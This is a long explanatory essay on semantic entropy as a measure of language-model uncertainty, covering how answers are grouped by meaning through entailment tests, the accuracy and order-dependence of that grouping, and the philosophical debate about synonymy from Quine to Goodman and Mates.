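# What counts as saying the same thing when measuring a language model's uncertainty

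## What does semantic entropy measure, and why must it know when two answers mean the same?

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers to one question differ in meaning. Researchers at the University of Oxford introduced it in 2023, mainly to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. Computing it involves asking the model the same question several times, grouping the answers that mean the same thing, and measuring how widely the answers spread across the groups. Grouping them requires judging whether two answers mean the same thing, and many of the difficulties with the measure come from that judgement.

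A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers on different runs, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At a low temperature, the software picks the most probable token almost every time.

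The variation can be a warning sign. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call this kind of error a confabulation, meaning a false answer that is also arbitrary, so that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off the random draws). In their example, a model given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats on every run, which resampling does not expose.

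Dates in a fixed format are easy to compare. Ordinary answers are harder because different words can give the same answer, as in Liang and colleagues' example of "10 cents" and "$0.10". Anyone counting different answers must therefore first decide which differences matter.

### From entropy over words to entropy over meanings

Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

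H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all the answers. If one answer has probability 1, the entropy is 0. If n answers are equally probable, it is ln n, which makes 0.69 for two answers and 2.30 for ten.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, the paper that introduced semantic entropy, show what goes wrong when one applies this formula directly to strings of words. Suppose that a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Counted as three separate answers, these give

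0.5 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.94.

Now replace "It's Paris" with "Rome". The probabilities have not changed, so the entropy is still 0.94, although the model now spreads its answers over three cities where before it named Paris nine times in ten. If we put "Paris" and "It's Paris" in one group with probability 0.9, the original case comes out at

0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33

while the case with Rome stays at 0.94. The grouping is what separates a model with many ways to say one thing from a model with many things to say.

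The general definition follows the same pattern. Write x for the question, s for an answer and c for a meaning group, that is, a set of answers treated as saying the same thing (papers call it a semantic cluster). The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), over all answers s in c.

Semantic entropy is then the entropy of the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), over all groups c.

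Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so researchers estimate the sum from a sample. Long answers also get tiny probabilities whatever they mean, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens, then rescale the group totals to add up to 1. They concede that the averaging has little theoretical justification, though it has had some success in practice.

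A simpler version, called discrete semantic entropy, ignores the token probabilities and counts the answers in each group. If nine of ten sampled answers fall in the Paris group and one in the London group, the groups' shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is again 0.33. It works with models whose providers do not release probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the full version.

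However, counting has a known bias: the estimate tends to be too low because a meaning that never appears in the sample adds nothing to the total. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared the discrete score at various sample sizes with a reference value, which they computed using the full version on 100 answers. With the usual ten answers, the discrete score was too low on average. They calculate that, under a simple model in which a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare, ten answers should miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four.

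Sorting errors raise the entropy when they split answers that share a meaning into different groups, and lower it when they merge answers that differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a wrong split from their own results. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" on one run and "1 October 1998" on others. The method put the year and the full date in different groups, and so flagged a confabulation where there was probably none. The blog post that accompanied the study, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, from the authors' Oxford research group, OATML, gives an example of a wrong merge. The system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames.

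### Entailment as the test of sameness

Most programs use entailment to make the equivalence judgement, the decision whether two answers say the same thing. In the strict logical sense, sentence A entails sentence B if B cannot be false while A is true. Language technology uses a looser sense. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, illustrate the difference with "There are Algerians in Paris" and "There are Algerians in France". Any ordinary reader would infer the second sentence from the first, but the inference is not strictly valid, because Paris could come to belong to another country.

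The looser sense became the working standard through a 2005 competition for programs that recognise entailment. Its organisers, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, wrote in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) that A entails B if people would typically infer B from A, given common background knowledge. They also counted inferences that were very probable but not certain. In one test pair, the first text reported an airport shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. The annotators accepted the inference that he died in 1993, although in theory he could have been badly wounded and died the year after.

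Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling a pair of sentences according to this relation, and an NLI model is a model trained to do it. Much of the training data comes from MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They gave paid workers a sentence and asked for three new ones: one that was definitely correct given the original (labelled entailment), one that might be correct (neutral) and one that was definitely incorrect (contradiction).

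One sentence can entail another without being entailed by it. "John bought a novel" entails "John bought a book", but not the reverse, since the book may have been an atlas. Kuhn and colleagues therefore count two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other, a test known in papers as bidirectional entailment and here as two-way entailment. They attach the question to both answers before comparing them, because the word "Paris" alone makes no claim and entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". Their only comment on whether sameness of meaning exists is a footnote saying that theories of meaning are contested and that one can set many of the disputes aside for a particular model and use.

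### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues made the method widely known with a study published in *Nature* in June 2024. They tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now old, on five sets of 400 questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, and one more at temperature 0.1 to stand for the model's best answer. They then checked how well the entropy predicted whether the best answer was wrong.

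Their main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The averages over the 30 combinations were as follows:

| Score | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over meaning groups | 0.790 |
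| P(True) | The model sees its own sampled answers, and the score is the probability it gives to its main answer being true | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | Entropy over word sequences | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict correctness | 0.687 |

So when one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the wrong one had higher semantic entropy about four times in five. Grouping by meaning accounts for the gain of 0.1 over plain entropy. The score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The test counted all wrong answers, including errors that repeat on each run, so the paper treats the score as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations alone.

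This experiment depends on two judgements of whether answers mean the same. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, judged whether the sampled answers entailed one another. GPT-4 then marked the best answers right or wrong, having been instructed to judge whether each meant the same as the reference answer. A mistake about sameness could therefore distort either the score or the marks used to check it. The authors compared both kinds of judgement with those of human raters and reported good agreement.

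Several recent papers report much lower figures. In *BEACON* (2026), a system that combines many signals to detect hallucinations, semantic entropy alone reaches an AUROC of 0.595. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. These figures don't refute the 2024 result, because the models and questions differ, and both papers grouped answers with a small NLI model, whereas the *Nature* study used GPT-3.5. The TruthfulQA figure also has a simpler explanation than bad grouping, because models repeat popular misconceptions consistently, which leaves little disagreement to measure.

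### A comparison, then a rule

Other researchers do blame the equivalence judgement. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, start by splitting semantic entropy and its relatives into two parts. One part compares the sampled answers two at a time, in the light of the question, and enters each result in a square table S, with a row and a column for every answer. The other part is a rule F that turns the whole table into one number, the uncertainty U:

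U = F(S).

For "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", a comparison that returns 1 for "same" and 0 for "different" yields this table.

| | Paris | It's Paris | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paris** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **It's Paris** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **London** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In semantic entropy, the table contains ones and zeros, and F uses them to identify the groups and compute their entropy. Other methods fill the table with graded similarities and use a different F.

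According to Hoche and colleagues, most research has tried to improve the rules, while taking the comparison from models built for other purposes. NLI models, for example, are bad at comparing answers of unequal length. For pairs of correct answers like "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris", the NLI comparison gave an average similarity of only 0.29. To measure how much the comparison matters, the researchers trained their own comparison model and substituted it for the old one without changing F. Across 18 combinations of model and question set, some with questions about images, the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726.

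That is larger than the gain from plain to semantic entropy in the *Nature* study, though the two experiments are too different for a strict comparison. The result also comes from NLI models, and a better judge of meaning may leave less room for improvement. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which general-purpose language models sorted short factual answers by meaning with about 94% accuracy. Most of the errors came from wrongly separating wordy refusals to answer.

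## How does a program decide that two answers mean the same?

Two-way entailment tests one pair of answers at a time, and a set of ten answers contains 45 pairs. Kuhn and colleagues built the test into a short algorithm that sorts the whole set, and Farquhar and colleagues used the same algorithm in the *Nature* study.

### The algorithm

The program takes the answers one at a time. The first answer opens the first meaning group. For every later answer, the program goes through the existing groups and does the following with each:

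1. It picks the group's first member and puts the question in front of both that member and the new answer.
2. It tests whether the first member entails the new answer.
3. It tests whether the new answer entails the first member.
4. If both tests come out as entailment, it adds the new answer to the group and stops. Otherwise it goes on to the next group.

An answer that matches no group opens a group of its own.

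Suppose the answers to "What is the capital of France?" arrive in the order "Paris", "London", "It's Paris", "Rome". The program puts "Paris" in a first group. It finds that "London" doesn't match "Paris", so it starts a second group. It finds that "It's Paris" matches "Paris" and adds it to the first group. "Rome" matches neither "Paris" nor "London", so the program starts a third group. It never compares "Rome" with "It's Paris", because "Paris" represents that group.

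With this shortcut, the number of comparisons for ten answers ranges from nine, if they all have the same meaning, to 45, if they all differ, and each comparison runs in both directions. Most questions need close to the minimum. When Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per trivia question from a model with 30 billion parameters, the program found an average of 1.9 groups where the model's main answer was right and 3.9 where it was wrong. The number of groups alone reached an AUROC of 0.79 on those questions, against 0.83 for semantic entropy. So on short trivia answers, most of semantic entropy's performance comes from the grouping, and the entropy formula adds a little.

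The algorithm uses only one of the NLI model's three labels, entailment. It therefore counts two answers as different whether they conflict or one merely adds a detail to the other.

### Why the question has to be there

The question turns a bare "Paris" into a claim, and it also determines which claim an answer makes. The answers "No" and "She never married" agree if the question was "Did she ever marry?" and contradict each other if it was "Did she stay single?". If it was "Did she have children?", neither answer implies the other. A program that compares only the two answers, without the question, can't get all three cases right.

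The program includes the question with the answers, in a format that depends on the type of model comparing them. For an NLI model, the program writes the question and the first answer, then a separator, then the question again and the second answer. For a general-purpose language model, Farquhar and colleagues state the question once at the top of the prompt and list the two answers below it. A drawback of the NLI format is that a question followed by a fragment does not look much like the full statements that the workers wrote for MultiNLI, the model's training data.

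### What carries out the test

Papers often call the program that makes the equivalence judgement a judge. Three kinds are in use.

Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, an NLI model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on MultiNLI. It is small enough that one comparison takes less time than generating a single token with the main model. But its standard for entailment comes from its training labels, so a researcher cannot ask it to apply a stricter or looser standard to, say, medical answers.

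A prompted language model is more flexible. In the *Nature* study, Farquhar and colleagues gave the model two possible answers, asked whether the first "semantically entail[s]" the second, and requested one of the three NLI labels. Their prompt didn't define entailment, so the model could apply either the strict or the loose sense. They tried DeBERTa and several general-purpose models, and chose GPT-3.5 because it agreed with human raters and led to good detection of confabulations. For a separate experiment on biographies, they used DeBERTa because it gave the highest AUROC on their training examples. Choosing a judge by AUROC is sensible if the aim is to catch errors, but the groups that best predict errors may not be the ones that best follow meaning.

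Several papers from 2026 ask a language model to sort the whole list of answers instead of testing them in pairs. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) takes its notion of equivalence from Kuhn and colleagues, but asks GPT-4o to group ten answers in a single call, where the pairwise method may need 90. The model then applies whatever standard the request describes, rather than an entailment test.

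The third kind of judge uses sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes for a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can treat each list as an arrow in space and measure how far apart two arrows end. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, replace the NLI model with such distances. They keep the question in front of each answer and scale every arrow to length 1. The distance d between two arrows then depends only on the angle θ between them:

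d² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

A clustering algorithm called K-medoids picks K of the answers as centres and assigns every other answer to the nearest centre. Raveendran and colleagues run it for each K from 2 to 10. They discard any result in which a group's members lie too far from their centre on average, then choose among the rest with a standard index that favours tight, well-separated groups. Another rule stops them from adding a group that brings little improvement.

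To define "too far", the researchers try limits from 0.10 to 0.50 (cosines from 0.995 down to 0.875) and keep the one that gives the best AUROC for each combination of model and question set. They report results competitive with the NLI version on four models of about seven billion parameters. An advantage is that the centre of each group is one of the actual answers, so a person can read it.

This method has drawbacks, though. Tuning the limit requires questions with known right answers, which the original method does not need. Distance is also the same in both directions, so it cannot show that "Paris" entails "France" but "France" does not entail "Paris". And as Raveendran and colleagues describe the procedure, it puts all the answers in one group only if their embeddings are practically identical, and otherwise makes at least two groups. Semantic entropy was meant to handle differences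 in wording, but nine answers of "Paris" and one of "It's Paris" would then form two groups, just as nine of "Paris" and one of "London" would, unless the initial clean-up of the text removed the difference.

### A looser rule for biographies

Farquhar and colleagues used a different test of sameness in their biography experiment. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage, split the texts into 150 factual claims, checked the claims by hand, and found 45 false. To score each claim, they had a model write six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, in as few words as possible, and the program sorted the three new answers and the original claim by meaning.

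Here two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Farquhar and colleagues call this a "non-defeating" check. They use it because DeBERTa misses some entailments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 find, so requiring entailment in both directions would split too many answers that belong together. Requiring only one direction also suits the set-up, because a claim is a full sentence and often contains something that the new answers, which can be as short as a single name, do not.

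The strict and loose rules disagree only when one direction comes out as entailment and the other as neutral. For example, a model asked where someone was born might answer "Paris" on one run and "France" on another. "Paris" entails "France", but someone born in France may not have been born in Paris, so the strict rule separates the two answers and the loose rule merges them. The loose rule would also have merged the year and the full date of the BSkyB launch, which the strict rule split in the same study.

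### How accurate is it?

Kuhn and colleagues checked their NLI model against their own reading. They took answers from a model with 13 billion parameters and labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets: TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and CoQA, where the model answers questions about a paragraph in front of it. The program agreed with the hand labels on 92.7% of the TriviaQA samples and 95.3% of the CoQA samples. (The main text of the paper gives 95.5% for CoQA, but no whole number out of 300 comes to that.)

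These figures are good, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, but they are easy to overrate because Kuhn and colleagues do not report how many of the samples actually matched. On CoQA, the program sorted every ten answers into fewer than two groups on average, even for questions the model got wrong. Most pairs of answers there probably mean the same, so a program that always output "same" might also have scored well.

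The error rate per question also differs from the error rate per pair, because sorting one question's answers takes several comparisons. If ten answers share one meaning, the program has to get nine comparisons right to put them all in one group. With 92.7% accuracy per comparison and independent errors, it would succeed about half the time (0.927⁹ ≈ 0.51). The true success rate is probably a good deal higher, because many of the ten answers will be identical word for word, and the program rarely misjudges those.

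The figures above come from ordinary sampling, and accuracy fell sharply when the answers became stranger. At a temperature of 1.5, where improbable words come up often, Kuhn and colleagues inspected 100 judgements on CoQA and found only 61% correct. Many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the source paragraph. The low accuracy is partly due to the task itself, since it is unclear even to a person whether two meaningless strings mean the same. At high temperatures on this question set, entropy over word sequences (adjusted for length) did better than semantic entropy.

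Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5. The *Nature* study sampled at 1, with newer models and a different judge, so neither the 93% nor the 61% applies directly to it. But the check does show that a judge's accuracy depends on the answers it compares, so a figure from short, well-formed trivia answers may not hold for a different model or a different kind of question.

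### The order of the answers

A program can safely compare each new answer with only one member of a group if sameness is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Any member can then represent the group. Farquhar and colleagues write that one comparison per group is enough "given the transitivity of semantic equivalence", and that they arbitrarily pick the first member.

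Suppose that transitivity fails. A matches B, B matches C, but A does not match C. If the answers arrive in the order A, B, C, the program puts B with A, compares C with A only, and opens a second group. The groups hold two thirds and one third of the answers, and the entropy is

−(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) = 0.64.

If B arrives first, both A and C match it. All three answers end up in one group and the entropy is 0. The full list of orders is as follows:

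| Order of arrival | Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A and B; C | 0.64 |
| A, C, B | A and B; C | 0.64 |
| C, A, B | C and B; A | 0.64 |
| C, B, A | C and B; A | 0.64 |
| B, A, C | A, B and C | 0 |
| B, C, A | A, B and C | 0 |

The sampled answers are independent draws, so their order carries no information about the model's uncertainty. Yet the same three answers get the lowest possible score in two of their six possible orders and a much higher one in the other four. Order can still affect the score in a larger sample. With four answers of type A, two of type B and four of type C, the score is 0 if a B comes first, which has a one in five chance of happening, and 0.67 otherwise.

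This can happen with real answers, and it follows from the loose rule for biographies. For a question about a birthplace, A could be "Paris", B "France" and C "Lyon". "Paris" and "Lyon" each entail "France", so each matches it, but they contradict each other. If "France" comes first, the algorithm puts all three answers in one group and reports no uncertainty.

Under the strict rule, the answer depends on what entailment means. Strict logical entailment is transitive. If B is true whenever A is, and C is true whenever B is, then C is true whenever A is. Entailment in the looser, everyday sense is not always transitive. For example, people told that an animal is a penguin will infer that it is a bird, and people told only that it is a bird will probably infer that it can fly, but people don't infer that a penguin can fly. NLI models learn from labels that reflect the looser sense, and they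 also make mistakes.

Kuhn and colleagues discuss the problem in an appendix. They call their test slightly "soft" because it sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. They concede that the groups are therefore not strictly unique and might depend on the order of the comparisons. In practice they did not find this a noticeable problem, since the matches they inspected were usually clear-cut, and they leave improvements to future algorithms. That seems fair for the trivia answers they looked at, though one would expect clear-cut matches when answers are only one or two words long. They also don't report how often a different order would have changed the groups.

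A stricter algorithm could require a new answer to match every member of a group before joining it. In the example, this would give 0.64 in all six orders, but it would need more comparisons, and B would still join whichever of its two neighbours the program reached first. Asking a language model to sort the whole list guarantees groups that don't overlap, but only because the model is instructed to put each answer in exactly one group, so it still has to choose one for B.

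### What the instructions count as the same

Researchers who ask a language model to sort answers have to write down what they mean by "the same". Four papers from 2026 print their instructions. All four give a model a question and a list of answers and ask it to group the answers by meaning, though the papers have different aims and only two use the groups to compute an entropy.

Xia and colleagues group answers to test whether a model's confidence stays the same when only the wording changes. They tell GPT-4o to ignore wording, length, fillers, "strengtheners or weakeners", and expressions of confidence and uncertainty. One of their examples marks "Jupiter" and "I think it's Jupiter" as equivalent. That choice is debatable, because a hedge such as "I think" expresses the uncertainty that semantic entropy is supposed to measure.

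In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) try to count the valid answers a model knows to an ambiguous question. They tell the model not to hedge when they ask for these answers, and they put answers that differ in "date, number, or specificity" in separate groups. In a second prompt, which compares answers in pairs, they instruct the model to reply "false" whenever equivalence is unclear, so doubtful pairs are split. This policy would raise the scores in a measure of entropy.

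By contrast, Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, group answers that share a core clinical idea, even if the answers differ in level of detail. They study whether mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion changes a model's accuracy and confidence on medical questions, and in one part of the study they use GPT-5-mini to group free-form answers and compute semantic entropy. Their instructions are not quite consistent, however. GPT-5-mini is supposed to group answers that recommend the same drug class, but also to separate answers that recommend different drugs. Lisinopril and enalapril are different drugs of the same class (both lower blood pressure by blocking the same enzyme), so the instructions conflict on whether to group an answer recommending one with an answer recommending the other.

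Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, use entropy to find which words in a question make it ambiguous. They limit answers to five words with no hedges, and group those that name the same entity, fact, number or date, so "22" and "22 episodes" count as the same answer. Of the four papers, only theirs includes a rule for refusals in the grouping instructions, which puts "Unknown", "I don't know" and similar answers in a group of their own.

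That last rule conflicts with the one in the *Nature* study. In the biography experiment, Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not provided". If a model refuses to answer on every run, the rule of Lee and colleagues puts all its answers in one group, so the entropy is 0, the same as for a model that gives the same confident answer each time. The *Nature* rule gives the refusing model the highest possible score. There is a case for each rule, since a model that always refuses is not being arbitrary but has not shown that it knows the answer.

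| Source | Hedges | Level of detail | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues (biographies) | No rule | Merge if one answer entails the other and they do not conflict | Maximal uncertainty if more than half refuse |
| Xia and colleagues | Ignore | Ignore length; no rule on precision | No rule |
| Tang and colleagues | Not allowed in answers | Keep apart | No rule |
| Testoni and Calixto | No rule | Ignore | No rule |
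| Lee and colleagues | Not allowed in answers | Merge if same entity, fact, number or date | One group of their own |

These choices can change the entropy computed from the same set of answers. In a made-up example, a model is asked ten times where a composer was born and answers "Vienna" six times, "Austria" twice and "I don't know" twice. Suppose the refusals form one group in either case. If the instructions are to ignore level of detail, "Vienna" and "Austria" merge, the groups hold eight and two answers, and the entropy is 0.50. If the instructions are to keep different levels of detail apart, the groups hold six, two and two answers, and the entropy is 0.95.

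Several of the instructions also move away from entailment and towards whether two answers name the same thing. Xia and colleagues list "Paris" and "The capital of France" as equivalent, and Tang and colleagues accept stage names and former names. The words alone don't guarantee that "Paris" and "the capital of France" refer to the same city, so judging them equivalent requires some knowledge of geography.

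The checks on these groupings were small and limited in what they tested. Two people and the model GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of the groupings that GPT-4o made for Xia and colleagues. The two people approved 97.5% and 96.5% of them, GPT-5.5 approved 90.5%, and all three approved 88.4%. The reviewers judged whether each grouping was acceptable under the given instructions, so they might also have accepted a different grouping of the same answers. Testoni and Calixto inspected 50 groups to see whether the answers inside each were similar. They could detect answers that were wrongly grouped together this way, but not answers that were wrongly separated, because they didn't compare answers from different groups.

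Testoni and Calixto call the task of grouping answers by meaning "inherently underdetermined", since several groupings may be valid depending on the level of abstraction. They argue that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. But reasonable groupings may give different scores. If a model recommends lisinopril five times and enalapril five times, grouping by drug class gives an entropy of 0, while grouping by drug gives 0.69, the highest possible value for two groups.

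## Is there such a relation as sameness of meaning?

Testoni and Calixto aim only for a reasonable grouping of answers, because they think several may be valid. Some mid-twentieth-century philosophers went further and doubted that there is any exact relation of sameness of meaning. Their objections are a limited problem for semantic entropy, because a program doesn't need a general theory of synonymy to sort answers to one question. But it does need a standard of sameness that is transitive and suits the purpose of the score. Two-way entailment, as programs apply it, doesn't guarantee either property.

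### Quine's circle

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine attacked the idea that some statements are true purely because of what their words mean. Philosophers call such statements analytic and other truths synthetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives "Pediatricians are doctors" as an analytic sentence and "Pediatricians are rich" as a synthetic one.

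Most analytic statements seem to depend on synonymy. "No bachelor is married", for example, is not a truth of logic as it stands, but it becomes one if we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". The result, "No unmarried man is married", stays true whatever words we put in place of "man" and "married". So to explain why the original sentence is analytic, we must first explain what makes two expressions synonyms, without assuming the notion of analytic truth.

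Two phrases can apply to the same things without having the same meaning. Quine's example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every creature that has one organ also has the other, the two phrases have the same extension, that is, they are true of exactly the same creatures. They still differ in meaning, since one is about hearts and the other about kidneys.

Quine then considers whether definitions explain synonymy. A dictionary may define "bachelor" as "unmarried man", but its author is reporting that people already use the two expressions alike, and the report can't make them synonyms. A definition does create synonymy when someone introduces a new abbreviation expressly to stand for a longer phrase, and Quine finds that case perfectly clear. He says other definitions rest on synonymy instead of explaining it.

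His next candidate is interchange. Perhaps two expressions are synonyms if either can replace the other in any sentence without turning a truth into a falsehood. There are some trivial exceptions, such as "bachelor of arts" and the sentence "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters", which Quine sets aside. He also ignores poetic quality and mental associations, since no two expressions match in those respects. The question is whether interchange guarantees what is left, which he calls cognitive synonymy. There is an argument that it does:

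1. "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are bachelors" is true.
2. If "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are interchangeable, then "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are unmarried men" is also true.
3. "Necessarily" yields a truth only when it stands in front of an analytic statement. So "All and only bachelors are unmarried men" is analytic, and the two expressions are synonyms.

The problem with this test is that "necessarily" makes sense only to someone who already understands "analytic". Quine calls the argument "not flatly circular, but something like it". Dropping the word doesn't help, because in a language without "necessarily" or anything like it, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are interchangeable too. The test then no longer separates synonyms from expressions that happen to apply to the same things.

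The last candidate comes from the verification theory of meaning, which equates a statement's meaning with how one would confirm or refute it. Two statements would then be synonymous if the same experiences counted for and against both. Quine replies that experience never tests a statement on its own. Someone whose observation conflicts with a statement can always keep the statement by giving up another, or by pleading hallucination, so no statement has a fixed set of experiences that one could compare with another's.

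Quine makes a strong case against every explanation of synonymy he considers, but it is less clear that he shows there is no such relation to explain. He grants that for most purposes sameness of extension is "the nearest approximation to synonymy we need care about", and objects only that it is too weak to support the notion of analytic truth.

### Does a relation need a definition?

H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) that Quine asks too much of an explanation. He seems to want a strict definition that avoids every term in the same family ("synonymous", "analytic", "necessary", "self-contradictory"), and few expressions could pass that test. People also explain "morally wrong" and "blameworthy" using other terms from the same family, but hardly anyone concludes that they are meaningless.

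Less formal explanations are available. Grice and Strawson imagine someone who says that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult theory in mathematical logic. We wouldn't believe it at first, but we would have to if the child explained the theory and answered questions about it. They then imagine someone who says that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that this is neither a figure of speech nor a claim about abnormal growth. We wouldn't know what to believe or disbelieve, and would suspect that the speaker didn't know what the words meant. The contrast between not believing and not understanding gives a learner some idea of logical impossibility without using any term from Quine's circle.

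Grice and Strawson also argue from how people use the words "analytic" and "synthetic". Those who have learned the words largely agree on how to apply them, even to sentences they have never met before. If people can sort an open-ended supply of new cases in the same way, they must be responding to some difference between the cases. Grice and Strawson admit that the agreement might come from a shared mistake, such as a false theory of language that everyone had absorbed. Even then, the cases would really differ, though not in the way people supposed.

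The same argument applies to "means the same as". If there were no such relation, it would be senseless to say that "bachelor" means the same as "unmarried man" but "creature with a heart" does not mean the same as "creature with a kidney", or to call a translation correct or incorrect. Grice and Strawson add that if it makes sense to ask what a sentence means, we can roughly define two sentences as synonymous if every true answer to "What does it mean?" for one is a true answer for the other. They conclude that someone who gives up sameness of meaning for sentences must also give up meaning, though they don't claim that the definition clarifies anything.

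They are less convincing when they try to repair the verification theory. They accept Quine's point that experience tests a statement only together with others, and suggest that two statements are synonymous if, given the same assumptions about the truth of other statements, the same experiences confirm or refute both to the same degree. But the result depends on which assumptions we allow. If we may assume that all and only creatures with hearts have kidneys, then the same evidence supports "It has a heart" and "It has a kidney", and they count as synonymous. If the match must hold under every possible assumption, then someone could assume that some bachelors are married, and even "bachelor" and "unmarried man" would not be synonymous. To exclude that assumption, we would have to say that it contradicts what "bachelor" means, and so rely on the notion of meaning we were trying to explain.

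One of Quine's examples shows how hard it can be to separate meaning from fact. He says that "9" and "the number of planets" name the same thing but differ in meaning, since it took astronomy to discover that they match. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto, and they now count eight. Grice and Strawson distinguish between giving up a statement because it turned out to be false and giving it up because a concept changed, and they would presumably say that the word "planet" changed its sense. But astronomers changed the definition partly because they had found other bodies like Pluto, so the case involves both new facts and a new meaning. Grice and Strawson allow for such cases, and say that there can still be clear cases when some are unclear. That seems right, but it leaves us with only a relation that has unclear cases.

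### Are any two expressions exactly alike in meaning?

Quine doubted that anyone had explained synonymy. Nelson Goodman's account of it, in *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949), implies that no two different words are exact synonyms.

Goodman wanted to explain meaning through the things that words apply to (their extensions), without appealing to ideas or essences. Words like "unicorn" and "centaur" make this difficult. Neither applies to anything, so their extensions are the same, but nobody would call them synonyms. Goodman therefore required two words with the same meaning to match both in their own extensions and in the extensions of all the compounds that contain them. "Unicorn" and "centaur" fail this test because pictures of both exist, and a unicorn-picture is not a centaur-picture.

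This test separates "unicorn" from "centaur", but it also separates words that seem synonymous. According to Goodman, the written phrase "a bachelor that is not an unmarried man" is a bachelor-description but not an unmarried-man-description. The compounds "bachelor-description" and "unmarried-man-description" therefore differ in extension, so by this test "bachelor" and "unmarried man" differ in meaning. The same argument works for any two words. Goodman concluded that likeness of meaning comes in degrees, and that people who say two terms mean the same usually mean that the terms are similar enough for the purpose at hand.

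The proof is easy to doubt, because it isn't obvious that a self-contradictory phrase describes bachelors more than it describes unmarried men. The compounds are also questionable, because if the meaning of "unicorn-picture" is not built from the meanings of "unicorn" and "picture", a speaker would have to learn every such compound separately. But one can accept Goodman's conclusion about degrees without the proof, and it fits the way people ordinarily talk about synonyms fairly well.

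Benson Mates reached a similar result by a different argument in *Synonymity* (1950). He argued against Rudolf Carnap's account of when two sentences express the same belief. Two sentences can be true in all the same circumstances and still express different beliefs. For example, someone may believe a simple truth of arithmetic and doubt a difficult theorem, although neither could be false. Carnap therefore compared sentences part by part, and called them intensionally isomorphic if they are built in the same way from parts that match in meaning. According to Church's summary in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief* (1954), Carnap proposed that two sentences express the same belief if and only if they are intensionally isomorphic.

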